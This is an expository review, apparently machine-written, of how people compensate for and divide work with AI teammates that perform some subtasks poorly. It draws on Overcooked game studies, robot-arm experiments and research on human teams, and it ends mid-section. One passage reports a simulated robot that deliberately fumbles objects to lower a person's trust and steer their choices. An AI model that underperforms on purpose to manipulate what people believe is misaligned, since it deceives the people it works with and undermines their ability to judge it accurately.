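# How people divide the work with an AI teammate that does some subtasks badly

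## Agents, tasks and what counts as compensation

When a person shares a task with an artificial agent and nobody has assigned roles, the person often takes over the parts the agent does badly. Researchers have studied this mainly in small experiments with cooperative video games and robots, and more recently with software agents that work on the same canvas or data file as a person.

For example, a person and an agent might play a cooking game together, earning points for every soup they deliver. The agent fills the pot well but never fetches a dish when the soup is ready. The person notices the first soup sitting in the pot, fetches a dish, plates the soup and delivers it, then does the same for the second. A few minutes later, the person is plating every soup and has stopped carrying ingredients.

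Something similar happens in real experiments. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), 114 people played such a game with several agents and were asked for comments afterwards. One participant described a partner who was "in charge" of filling the pot while the participant plated and delivered, and thought this was the most efficient way to work. The comment doesn't show whether the partner was bad at plating or had simply got to the pot first, and these two cases need different names.

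An agent here is any artificial teammate, whether a game-playing program, a robot or a language-model system. A subtask is a separable part of the joint task, such as loading the pot or delivering a dish. A subtask is weak if the agent does it more slowly or less reliably than its other subtasks, or doesn't do it at all. Compensation means that the person does, redoes or works around a subtask because the agent does it badly. If this leads to a stable pattern of who does what that nobody assigned, the team has an emergent division of labor.

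### The Overcooked kitchen

Most of the game experiments use one environment. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built it as a stripped-down copy of Overcooked, a commercial video game about running a kitchen. Two players move around a small grid. At each time step a player can move in one of four directions, stay put, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. A soup goes like this:

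1. A player takes an onion from a dispenser and puts it in a pot. The pot needs three.
2. The soup cooks for 20 time steps.
3. A player fetches a dish and uses it to take the soup out of the pot.
4. A player carries the soup to the serving area.

Each delivery gives both players 20 points, whoever did the work. A player can hold only one thing at a time, so every soup takes three trips with onions and one with a dish, and the players have to split those trips. The joint result is the team score, which many papers call task reward.

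Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchen layouts, and two of them matter most for compensation. In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the room. One player can reach the ingredients and dishes but can only pass them across to the other, who needs them to cook and deliver. In Counter Circuit, a loop runs around a central counter, and one player can cook and deliver alone by walking it. Two players do better if one passes onions across the counter, but the layout doesn't require it.

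*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair of layouts to contrast required cooperation, where the team can reach its goal only if both members take part, with optional cooperation, where one member could reach it alone.

The layout therefore limits how much a person can compensate. In Forced Coordination, if the agent on the ingredient side never passes a dish, the person on the other side cannot plate anything and the score stays at zero. In Counter Circuit, the person can fetch the dish, so the score can rise even if the agent never touches one.

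### Where weak subtasks come from

Agents in these experiments mostly learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation) to favour those that earned more reward. The easiest way to supply a partner is self-play, which *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) defines as one policy controlling all the players and interacting with itself.

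Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation, where the other player's mistakes hurt both players instead of helping the agent. They illustrated this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent takes the branch that guarantees 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 because the human blunders. In the cooperative tree, the agent takes the branch that leads to the best joint result, worth 8, but the human makes a poor choice at the next step and the team gets 1.

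An agent trained only with copies of itself also acquires habits that no one else shares. In Asymmetric Advantages, a layout with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. The agent would wait for the person to empty the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. It could fill a pot well, but using the bottom pot was a weak subtask when it worked with a person. Carroll and colleagues offered these observations as speculation rather than measurements.

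They did test a remedy. They recorded people playing with people, trained a model to imitate the recorded moves, and then trained an agent with that model as its partner. Sixty people each played all five layouts with one of three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher in three layouts than the other two, which had trained only with themselves or with other agents, and it scored about the same as the better of them in the remaining two layouts. However, its training had gone poorly for one player position in the Asymmetric Advantages layout, where it left most of the hard work to its simulated partner.

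The advantage was also smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guessed that people had learned to get a decent result from the self-play agents, which the simulated human could not do. If so, people's workarounds narrowed the measured gap between better and worse teammates even in the study that introduced the game.

Later work aimed for zero-shot coordination, the ability of agents to work with partners they have never met. Strouse and colleagues proposed a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that each developed its own habits, and saved untrained, half-trained and fully trained snapshots of each. They then trained a new agent with these frozen snapshots as partners. Without the untrained and half-trained snapshots, average deliveries beside an untrained partner fell from 8.6 per round to 1.0. With human partners,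 the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than agents trained through self-play or with a human model, and participants preferred it.

A pool of training partners can still leave out the way a particular person plays. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so the pool contains only onion cooks. When a person who prefers tomato soup starts making one, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it.

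In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found a simpler explanation for most failures with new partners, which is that the agents meet situations that never came up in training. In Counter Circuit, ordinary self-play agents averaged 163 points when paired with themselves and 59 when paired with agents from separate training runs. When the researchers started training rounds from a wider range of kitchen states, the average with separately trained partners rose to 140. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely.

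The 2025 comparison paired agents with agents, so it does not show how much of the trouble agents have with people comes from the same source. But Gessler and colleagues also tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, in the simplest layout. When a human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, although they could still do every step needed for the next soup. So an agent that does a subtask badly with one partner may still have the skill and can do it well with another.

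Agents have improved since Carroll and colleagues' 2019 study, so its observations don't describe current ones. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) split the agent into one part that chooses the next subtask and another that carries out the movements. When paired with people, this agent outscored agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play and agents trained with a human model by more than 18 percent.

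The test kitchens have also changed in ways that make it harder for a team to succeed through one competent player's work. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses layouts in which players who work independently do not earn a high score, and *NestRL* (2026) uses a version with several recipes that requires coordination.

### Shared workspaces

The kitchen is a narrow setting, with very few products and no way to talk. The other common setting is the shared workspace. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, describe it as a setting in which all participants have the same tools, files and message channel, and settle the split of the work as they go. The "humans" in their experiments are language models in human roles, so the study offers a useful definition but not evidence about people. Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024),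 in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*, built a simulated workspace to compare degrees of agent autonomy. Several objects typically need attention at once, the abilities of person and agent overlap, and no wall or rule determines who handles which object.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, had professional designers and a language-model agent work on the same canvas in Figma, a design program. Their first version showed that software can obstruct compensation much as a counter does in Overcooked. The agent could not tell a designer's edits from its own and sometimes reversed or misread them, and designers who ran into this stopped intervening. A second version tracked who had changed what. Twelve designers made 255 requests to it, and during about a third of these, they worked on the canvas while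 the agent was still running.

### The forms of compensation

The simplest form of compensation is taking over the subtask, as the person who plates every soup does. On the Figma canvas, designers sometimes completed a subtask that was still on the agent's list while the agent worked on another.

Redoing the agent's work is different because it adds the person's effort to the effort the agent has already made. Some designers corrected details such as spacing by hand because that was easier than describing the change. The basic kitchen offers little to redo, since any onion in the pot is as good as another.

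People can also arrange their own work so that it no longer depends on the agent. A designer copies the agent's half-finished page and develops the copy elsewhere. A player in Counter Circuit carries each onion around the whole loop instead of leaving onions on the counter for an agent that ignores them. This form of compensation is easy to miss in a log of actions because the person never works on the agent's subtask.

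Commanding the agent is a borderline case of compensation. The agent still does the subtask, but only after the person has watched it, seen the problem and given an instruction. Designers could give these instructions by voice, but players in the standard Overcooked kitchen cannot, because the game has no action for sending a message. The Overcooked experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about commanding.

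Every form of compensation is defined by the person's reason for doing the work. Son and colleagues identified six triggers that led designers to step in, and a drop in the quality of the agent's work was only one, present in 15 percent of requests. In another 15 percent the designer wanted to see or use a result sooner, and in 4 percent the agent's unfinished work had given the designer a new idea. In the kitchen, McDonald and Gonzalez saw people take a growing share of the deliveries beside an agent that could do most of the job alone. Counting who did what doesn't distinguish these cases from compensation, so calling a takeover compensation requires some evidence that the agent was worse at the subtask, or that the person thought so.

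Reliance is the opposite of compensation. The person leaves the subtask to the agent and acts on the assumption that it will get done. Both usually occur in the same team. The person who plates every soup relies on the agent for every onion, and has nothing to plate if the agent stops filling the pot.

If an experimenter assigns plating to the person, then plating is the person's job and doesn't count as compensation, however badly the agent would have done it. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026), a review of 53 papers, separates functional roles, which members cannot swap because they need different expertise, from divisional roles, where each member could do every part. Taking over a subtask requires something like divisional roles, in that the person, at least, must be able to do the agent's part.

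An agent can also cover for a partner's weaknesses. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) pairs a fully capable agent with simulated partners that lack particular abilities, including one that cannot handle plates or deliver. This is a problem in agent design rather than compensation, which, as defined above, is something people do.

When a person plates the soups, the first question is whether the team delivers more, since the person could have used each trip with a dish to carry an onion instead. Biswas and colleagues also warn that a person may make up for an idle or unadaptive agent and so produce a good team score, which masks the agent's failure from anyone who looks only at the score. They found that scores and cooperation can diverge. Plating also adds to the person's workload, through both the extra trips and the need to notice that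 the soup is ready and that the agent is not coming for it.

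## How a person decides to take over a subtask

Suppose a soup is ready and the agent walks past it. Before fetching a dish, the person has to notice that the agent isn't going to, form some idea of why, and judge whether they have the capacity to do it themselves. Research on human teams is strongest on how people judge the reason and their own capacity, while experiments with robots are stronger on what people notice and when they step in. People can skip some of these steps, and sometimes they act before anything has gone wrong.

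### Seeing a failure

People often start with a wrong idea of what a robot can do. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) studied how people correct this. A person and a robot arm cleared a table together and were scored on how many objects ended up in the bins. The person could put two cups in a blue bin, and the robot could put two bottles in a red one.

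The robot had two limits that the person didn't know about. It had no information about where a green bin stood, so its arm could push that bin and knock the blue one off the table, cups included. It also couldn't lift the farther bottle while that bottle was full of water. The person could get around both limits by moving a bin out of the way and emptying the bottle, which gives these scores:

| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
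|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, each robot action *i* is a row of this table and each human action *j* is a column. The person works from a private version of the table, which may be wrong, and picks the best reply to whatever the robot is doing:

person's action = the *j* that maximizes r^H(*i*, *j*)

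Here r^H(*i*, *j*) is the score the person expects from that pair of actions. After each round, the person has probability α of learning the true scores in the row that the robot played, and otherwise learns nothing. The person therefore learns the scores one row at a time. Someone who has seen the arm knock over the blue bin will move a bin next time, but still has no reason to empty the bottle.

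With α at 0.9, the value in the experiment, the predicted total is higher if the robot fails early. If it goes for both bottles in all three rounds, the model predicts 0 points, then 3.6, then almost 4, or about 7.6 in total. If it goes for the closest bottle every time, the total is about 6.8. The robot therefore began by attempting a lift it couldn't do, which led to one bad round but showed the person its limit.

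Sixty people took part. The comparison robot planned as if one failure would teach people the whole table, so it began with the closest bottle and went for both in the second round. Teams with the robot that revealed its limit first scored 42 percent higher when the robot had to infer what the person had learned, and 52 percent higher when the experimenter asked the person after each round and entered the answer.

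In one group, the comparison robot had to infer what people had learned. Six out of ten people in that group didn't realize from the first round that the robot couldn't lift the far bottle, and they left it full. In the matching group, which had seen the robot fail at that lift, 73 percent made sure the bottle was empty in the second round, and everyone did by the third. The experimenter had helped them by saying that the motors had exceeded their limits and explaining how this relates to distance and force.

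An agent that never fetches a dish gives no error message. It goes somewhere else, and the person has to notice that it didn't fetch the dish. That is probably harder than noticing a stalled arm, although the 2017 experiment didn't test this.

### Judging the cause

Once people see a teammate failing, they look for a reason. Psychologists call such an explanation an attribution, and LePine and Van Dyne (2001), in *Peer Responses to Low Performers*, built a model of helping on it. In their model, the low performer's cognitive ability, conscientiousness and job experience influence how peers explain the failure. Peers consider whether the cause lies in the person or in the situation, whether the person could control it, and whether it will last. Their explanation then shapes which of four responses they choose:

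- compensating, by doing the low performer's work themselves
- training the low performer
- motivating the low performer, for instance through criticism or threats
- rejecting the low performer, for instance by shutting them out of the group.

Jackson and LePine tested the model in 2003 by giving undergraduates short written descriptions of a poor performer, varying the person's ability and motivation. *If at First You Don't Try, Don't Expect Others to Help You* (Harkrider, 2012) summarizes the results. Students who read about low ability thought the person had little control over the problem, felt sympathy and were more willing to compensate for them. Students who read about low motivation thought the person could control the problem, felt little sympathy and were more likely to reject them. *Perspective-Taking and Reactions Toward Poor Performers in Groups* (Halfmann and Thürmer, 2025),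 a review of ten articles, reports that low ability was associated with training the person and low effort with motivating them.

So teammates tend to compensate for or train a low performer who can't control the cause of the problem, and to motivate or reject one who can. The choice within each pair should also depend on whether the cause will last, because training is pointless if the person can't improve. The evidence on this is less consistent. *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Felps, Mitchell and Byington, 2006) links rejection to lasting, uncontrollable causes, which is hard to reconcile with students rejecting the person who could have tried harder.

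These students were also predicting their own behavior. Kerr measured actual behavior in 1983 with a physical task. People whose partner did badly through lack of ability worked harder than they did alone. If the partner was able but performed poorly, they worked less, apparently to avoid being exploited, which psychologists call the sucker effect. However, in 2012 Gupta planted a low performer in four-person teams, gave either low effort or low ability as the reason, and found no such difference. The evidence that people respond differently to these two causes is therefore stronger for what they say they would do than for what teams actually do.

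Low effort doesn't always annoy people equally. In Harkrider's experiment, students were harsher on a teammate who did badly at a very difficult task if the teammate had never tried than if they had given up once the difficulty became clear. In experiments by Thürmer and Kunze, which Halfmann and Thürmer review, low effort drew worse reactions than low ability only when it seemed to come from not caring about the group's goal. This suggests that people care about whether the low performer wants the group to succeed.

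### A partner that nobody can train or motivate

The agent in the standard Overcooked kitchen runs a fixed policy, so nothing the player does during the game will teach it to fetch dishes or make it try harder. The human research didn't use partners like this, so applying its findings to them is an inference.

With a fixed partner, training and motivating are not options. The player can't remove the agent from the kitchen either, but can restructure the work to stop depending on it, which Felps and colleagues count as a subtle kind of rejection. A player in Counter Circuit who carries every onion around the loop is both rejecting the agent in this sense and compensating by working around it. The player can also leave the subtask undone and accept a lower score.

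People should also see fewer possible explanations for an AI teammate's failures than for a human's. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, assume that trust in a robot depends mainly on how able it seems, because automation has no intentions. If players think this way, they will see an agent that ignores a finished soup as unable rather than lazy, and research on human teammates predicts that they will compensate. But an agent that fills the pot perfectly and then stands in a corner looks a lot like Kerr's capable partner who wouldn't work. Some players may respond as Kerr's participants did, by holding back, even though this loses them points.

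Agents that take instructions, like the one in Figma, leave people a further choice that is closer to training.

### Judging one's own capacity

Even a sympathetic teammate may be too busy to help. Researchers who study human teams use the term "backing-up behavior" for help that a member chooses to give so that a teammate can do their own job. Porter and others, who gave this definition in 2003, also introduced the question of whether the teammate's need is legitimate. A need is legitimate if it arises from something the teammate can't control, such as an unfair share of the work.

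Porter, Gogus and Yu (2010) had 276 business students, in 69 teams, work through several rounds of a computer simulation. About half the teams had a problem with how the work was distributed, which the researchers treated as one sign of legitimate need. In those teams, monitoring each other's performance improved the team's results. Backing-up behavior also helped only in teams with this problem, and its benefit shrank as members became more skilled. These results concern when help is useful, rather than how readily people offer it.

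In a later experiment, Porter, Gogus and Yu (2011, *Does Backing Up Behavior Explain the Efficacy–Performance Relationship in Teams?*) had 104 teams of four defend an airspace on a simulated radar screen. Each member was responsible for one quarter of the screen and had a different kind of vehicle. At some point, each member faced a wave of enemy tracks too large to handle alone. The researchers measured such help by counting how often teammates cleared those tracks from the overloaded member's quarter.

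Teams that had rated themselves as more capable before the task gave more of this help and scored higher. One explanation is that confident members think the team can absorb someone's extra work. But the researchers didn't vary confidence experimentally, so something else about those teams may have caused both the confidence and the help.

Ramser (2021) proposes that people compare their own resources with others' before they help, but this still needs to be tested against behavior. Misjudging capacity matters because helpers can neglect their own work, as *Harmful Help* (2008) found.

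A player in the kitchen can judge much of this by looking. Someone holding an onion has to put it down before fetching a dish, while someone waiting for a soup to cook may have nothing better to do. Spare time alone can be enough reason to take over a subtask. In the experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues, three of eleven people in one group emptied the far bottle in the first round, before they could have known that the robot needed it, because they had enough time.

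Legitimacy is harder to apply to an agent. By the standard people apply to each other, an agent stuck behind the counter in Forced Coordination deserves help more than one standing idle beside a finished soup. But the player earns the same points for delivering the soup in either case, so a player who cares only about the score has no reason to treat them differently.

### Stepping in before anything has failed

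People also do extra work when they merely expect a partner to do badly. Williams and Karau (1991) called this social compensation. In *Social loafing and social compensation*, they proposed that people work harder in a group than alone if they expect poor work from the others and the task matters to them.

In the first of three experiments, participants thought of as many uses for a pair of scissors as they could and wrote each one on a slip of paper. Some put the slips in a box of their own, and others put them in a shared box. People who had scored low on a questionnaire about trusting others came up with more uses when the box was shared, while people with medium or high scores came up with fewer.

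In the second experiment, the researchers controlled what participants expected of their partner. While the experimenter was out of the room, an accomplice said either that he would work hard or that he wasn't planning to. Participants, who believed the task was related to intelligence, compensated for the partner who planned to slack off. In the third experiment, the accomplice claimed to be good or bad at such tasks, and the researchers varied how serious the study seemed. In the less serious version, an unprofessional student ran the study to make up for unfinished coursework. Participants compensated for an unskilled partner too, but only if the task seemed to matter.

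The second experiment is hard to reconcile with Kerr's finding that people reduced their effort when a capable partner didn't work. The importance of the task may explain the difference, since Williams and Karau's participants thought it reflected their intelligence. Those participants could also compensate only by producing more of the same thing, not by taking over one part of the job and leaving the rest to the partner.

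Expectations can also come from stereotypes. Plaks and Higgins found in 2000 that people worked harder when their partner belonged to a group stereotyped as bad at the task. A player who thinks programs are clumsy might likewise start plating soups before the agent has a chance to.

The robot study by Chen and colleagues, an extended version of their *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, comes closer to a real takeover. A robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The robot could handle everything on the table, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving the glass because they were afraid the glass would break.

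Two equations describe this choice. The first turns trust into a belief about one particular object:

b = S(γθ + η)

Here b is the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will manage the object, and θ is their trust in the robot on a scale from 1 to 7. The constants γ and η differ from object to object. S is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The second equation gives the probability P that the person stays put:

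P = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

The expression in brackets is the average reward the person can expect from letting the robot try. Stepping in always earns 0, so the person is more likely than not to stay put if this average is above 0. The table applies the formula to someone who gives the robot a 60 percent chance with every object:

| Object | Reward if the robot succeeds | Reward if it fails | Chance that the person steps in |
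|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 35% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 60% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 86% |

This person thinks the robot will probably manage the glass but still usually takes it themselves. By the formula, they would be more likely to leave the glass to the robot only if they gave it a better than 75 percent chance of success. The percentages in the last column are calculated, not measured, but the participants' behavior followed the same pattern. They let the robot try for a bottle even when they trusted it little, but took the glass themselves unless they trusted it more.

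A takeover therefore doesn't prove that the person thinks the agent is bad at the subtask. Someone who takes the glass at 60 percent is guarding against the chance that it breaks. In Overcooked, nothing breaks and a bad move mostly wastes time, so this motive should matter less there than with glassware or a client's data file.

Chen and colleagues also modeled how trust changes. In their model, a person's next trust rating is on average aθ + c, where θ is their current trust and a and c depend on what just happened to the object. They estimated a and c from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after a success and fell after a failure, and it fell further if it had been high. The planner in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023)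 uses a similar loop, in which the robot's performance affects trust and trust affects takeovers.

The researchers then tested a robot that used this model of trust to plan. It moved the bottles first and the glass last, while a comparison robot started with the glass because it was worth the most. Neither robot ever failed. People took over the glass less often with the robot that used the model, by 31 percent among 201 people online and by 71 percent among 20 people who worked with a real arm. Teams with that robot also earned more in both settings.

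Whether trust was the reason is less certain. Average trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early successes raising trust more than late ones. Adding trust to the model of people's choices improved its fit only slightly, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it, and the model with trust had more constants to adjust.

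People can also trust a robot too much. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would break the glass nine times out of ten, so the person ought to step in. They also allowed the robot to fail on purpose. Their planner had the robot reach for the can first to test whether the simulated person would let it. If so, the robot then deliberately fumbled the bottles, which lowered trust enough for the person to take the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, with no real people involved, this strategy scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximize trust.

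The simulated robot misleads the person about the bottles so that they make the right decision about the glass, whereas the robot in the 2017 experiment showed people a real limit by attempting a lift it couldn't do. The trick also depends on people having a single level of trust in the whole robot, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In the model by Nikolaidis and colleagues, people learn about each robot action separately, so a dropped bottle wouldn't change what they believe about the glass. That model better fits the six people who saw the blue bin fall and still left the far bottle full.

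When people took over a subtask, their trust in the robot stayed about the same or fell slightly. Someone who always carries the glass themselves never sees the robot carry it, so they get no evidence that would lead them to stop taking over.

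## How roles settle over repeated play

A player who fetches one dish has taken over a single delivery. This becomes a role only if the player does it again and the agent keeps doing something else. In the kitchen, the first takeover makes both more likely.

Suppose the person fetches a dish while the soup is cooking, then plates and delivers the soup. The agent has nothing left to plate, so its only useful job is to bring onions for the next soup. By the time that soup is ready, the agent may be holding another onion, while the person has come back from the serving area empty-handed. Fetching the next dish is therefore easier for the person than for the agent, and it gets easier each time because the person learns the route and comes to expect onions from the agent.

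Biologists explain the division of labor in insect colonies in a similar way. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* (Kreider, Janzen and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual model, in which each animal starts a task only when the signal for it reaches that animal's threshold. The animal with the lowest threshold acts first, which weakens the signal and keeps it from reaching the others' thresholds. Likewise, a person who goes for a dish a few steps sooner than the agent can end up plating every soup, even if the agent would have gone for it a moment later.

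Kreider and colleagues showed in a simulation that a group can split its work even when its members start out identical. The 100 simulated animals foraged when hungry and otherwise looked after the young. When each animal kept its own food, it alternated between the two jobs. When foragers gave half their food to an animal at the nest, they soon got hungry and had to go out again, while the animals they had fed could stay. Sharing food raised the group's score from −1 to about 0.6 on a scale where −1 means strict alternation, 0 means random switching and 1 means full specialization.

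The animals were simulated, so the result shows only that this kind of feedback can be enough. But it means a stable split between a person and an agent doesn't prove that either is bad at anything.

### How long two people take

Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone (2021), in *Self-organized division of cognitive labor*, measured how long two people take to settle on a way to split the work when they cannot talk. Forty-five pairs of students played 60 rounds of a search game. In each round, a unicorn was either hidden under one of 64 tiles or absent, and both players had to say whether it was there. A correct answer earned 32 points and a wrong one lost 64. Each player also lost a point for every tile that both had turned over, so the best plan was to search separate parts of the grid and trust the other player's report on the rest.

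Of the 45 pairs, 26 reached a stable split. None did so before round 11, and most needed about 20 rounds. They used only four kinds of split: left and right, top and bottom, inside and outside, and all and nothing. In an all-and-nothing split, one player searched the whole grid and the other searched none of it.

Players mostly repeated what they had done after a high score and changed it more after a low one. Psychologists call this rule "win stay, lose shift". It helps explain why a player who has successfully plated one soup also plates the next, even if the player hasn't compared every possible way to share the work.

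The pairs also had to work out who would adapt and who would not. With a fixed agent, only the person can adapt, so roles might settle faster than they do between two people, although nobody has compared the two in this game.

### Twenty rounds with a fixed agent

The closest evidence from the kitchen game comes from McDonald and Gonzalez. They rebuilt Cramped Room, a small layout with one pot where both players can reach everything, and trained an agent for it through self-play. They recruited 29 people online to play 20 rounds each with this agent, and another 40 to play in pairs. After they removed participants who were inactive or left the page, 23 people who played with the agent and 18 human pairs remained.

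Over the 20 rounds, the people working with an agent made a growing share of their teams' deliveries. The number of soups these teams delivered didn't change significantly, while the human pairs improved steadily.

The agent's policy never changed, so the shift in deliveries must have started with the person. The agent could still act differently in later rounds, because its actions depend on the situation. If the person is already holding a dish, for example, the agent may go for an onion instead. This fits the feedback described above, but McDonald and Gonzalez counted only who made each delivery, so their results don't show whether the agent took on more of the onions.

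Their results also fit compensation poorly. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per round, far more than a person and an agent together, so the agent was clearly able to deliver. McDonald and Gonzalez say the agent could do most of the task alone, and suggest that the score stayed flat because the agent's skill hid people's progress, even though they probably kept learning. If so, the people took over a subtask that the agent already did well.

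They may have had other reasons to do this. Delivering is the step that visibly earns points, and participants also received a bonus of three cents per dish delivered. Anyone who thought the bonus counted only their own deliveries had a reason to make more of them. Participants first saw a simulated waiting room and were asked afterwards whether they thought their partner was human, so some may not have known it was a program.

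The comparison with human pairs is weaker still, since the researchers recruited the two groups separately and didn't assign people to them at random. McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a demonstration of their software, not as a definitive psychological experiment. The study shows that the division of work can change while the team score stays the same, but not why people changed it.

### When the task itself favors specialists

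People and agents might also specialize because the kitchen makes it more efficient. If there is only one pot, two players who each try to make whole soups will get in each other's way, however skilled they are. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a formula adapted from Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to estimate how much faster a program runs when several processors share the work.

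The formula estimates how much a team gains when one more player joins and everyone does every subtask. It takes three steps:

1. Work out what fraction of the task each subtask takes up. For subtask *i* this is f(i), the length of the path a player has to walk for it divided by the total length for all subtasks. Cooking counts as 10 time steps.
2. Find the subtask's capacity, B(i), which is how many players can do it at once. Too few pots or a narrow passage will lower it.
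3. Calculate the speed-up from adding the Nth player to that subtask, s(i) = min(N, B(i)) / min(N − 1, B(i)).

The speed-up for the whole task is then

S = 1 / Σ [f(i) / s(i)]

For two players, s(i) is 2 if both can do the subtask at once and 1 if only one can. If *c* is the fraction of the task that only one player can do at a time, the formula becomes S = 2 / (1 + c). Two players work twice as fast as one when *c* is 0, and 1.33 times as fast when *c* is 0.5. The lower S is, the less the team gains from two generalists, and the more reason the players have to split the subtasks between them.

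To test this, Mieczkowski and colleagues needed a measure of specialization. They counted how often each player did each of seven actions, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of proportions:

JSD = ½ D(P₁, M) + ½ D(P₂, M)

P₁ and P₂ are the two players' proportions, M is their average, and D measures how far one set of proportions is from another. The result is 0 if both players divide their actions the same way and 1 if they have no action in common. If one player only places onions and the other splits their actions equally between placing onions and serving, the result is about 0.31.

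In the first experiment, the researchers generated 3,200 kitchens with different layouts, recipes and numbers of workstations, and trained pairs of agents in each. About three quarters of the pairs scored at least 0.5 for specialization. The average score was 0.77 in kitchens with one pot and 0.57 in those with two, and it was also higher in kitchens with narrow passages. The correlation between S and specialization averaged −0.49 across the layouts, which is moderate and in the direction the formula predicts.

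Larger kitchens also produced more specialists, regardless of their bottlenecks, so the second experiment kept every kitchen at five by five squares. The correlation strengthened to −0.67. A simple classifier given only S distinguished specialist teams from generalist teams with 91 percent accuracy. Average specialization was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two.

This could instead explain what McDonald and Gonzalez saw. Loading, cooking and plating all depended on the one pot in their kitchen, so the formula would predict some specialization even between equally good players. The agents that Mieczkowski and colleagues trained in versions of Cramped Room had an average specialization score of 0.60.

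But the formula cannot rule out compensation. It assumes that all players are equally able, and Mieczkowski and colleagues note that differences in skill can also produce specialists. It also ignores the cost of switching between subtasks and doesn't cover players who swap roles as they go. Most importantly, it predicts whether players will specialize but not who will take which part. If people are compensating, they should take on the agent's weak subtask, plating when the agent is bad at plating and carrying onions when it is bad at loading the pot.

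Kreider and colleagues suggest moving an animal to another group to see whether it keeps its job. A similar test for people would pair them with a different agent. Someone who plates because the first agent did it badly should plate less with an agent that does it well, while someone who simply likes delivering soup should keep doing so with either. McDonald and Gonzalez kept each person with the same agent for all 20 rounds, so their results cannot separate these two cases.

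### Taking the complementary role to a robot

If roles come from feedback or from the task, a person should be able to fit in with a machine that already plays one role. Older research tested this with a crank that two people turned together to reach a target. In a 2006 experiment, pairs reached the target faster than individuals. In *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams*, Reed and Peshkin (2008) reported that human pairs had spontaneously specialized.

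In *Replicating Human-Human Physical Interaction*, Reed, Patton and Peshkin (2007) replaced one of the two people with a robot programmed to play one of the usual human roles. They expected the other person to adopt the complementary role. Participants believed they were working with a human, but they didn't specialize as they would have with one. Reed and colleagues concluded that people doing physical tasks together negotiate their roles in very subtle ways.

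The crank research supports the idea that people settle into roles with each other spontaneously, but it counts against the idea that they will automatically do whatever a machine leaves undone. This may be less of a problem in the kitchen, where people can more easily see what still needs doing. A finished soup sits in the pot until someone fetches a dish. Two people on a crank push on the same object at the same moment, and they can't easily tell which part of the movement the other is leaving to them. No experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

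Later work on physical tasks shows that the set-up matters too. In *Role specialization enables superior task performance by human dyads than individuals*, Takai, Fu and colleagues (2025) had people move a virtual beam forward while keeping it level, either in pairs with one handle each or alone with both handles. They told the two people in each pair that they were doing separate experiments and should ignore each other.

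In one version, the beam turned around a hidden point far to the left, so one handle had a slightly shorter lever than the other. Pairs gradually developed different roles, with one person leading and using more force, and then kept the beam more level than individuals did. In the other version, the beam turned around its center and both levers were the same length. Individuals did better than pairs when no clear roles emerged.

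Simulations showed that people could complete either version with equal roles, so the uneven levers encouraged a split without forcing one. In an earlier experiment of this kind, the person with the shorter lever always led, so position alone can decide who gets which role. Similarly, a kitchen player who starts next to the dishes may end up plating because they are closest, and an observer could mistake that for compensating for a teammate's weakness.

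Takai and colleagues studied only pairs of people, so their results don't overturn the earlier finding with the robot.

### Why a settled role is hard to undo

A role can outlast the reason for it. Suppose the agent is bad at plating, so the person takes over, and the developer later replaces the agent with a version that plates well. The person still reaches the dishes first, so they never see that the new version can plate.

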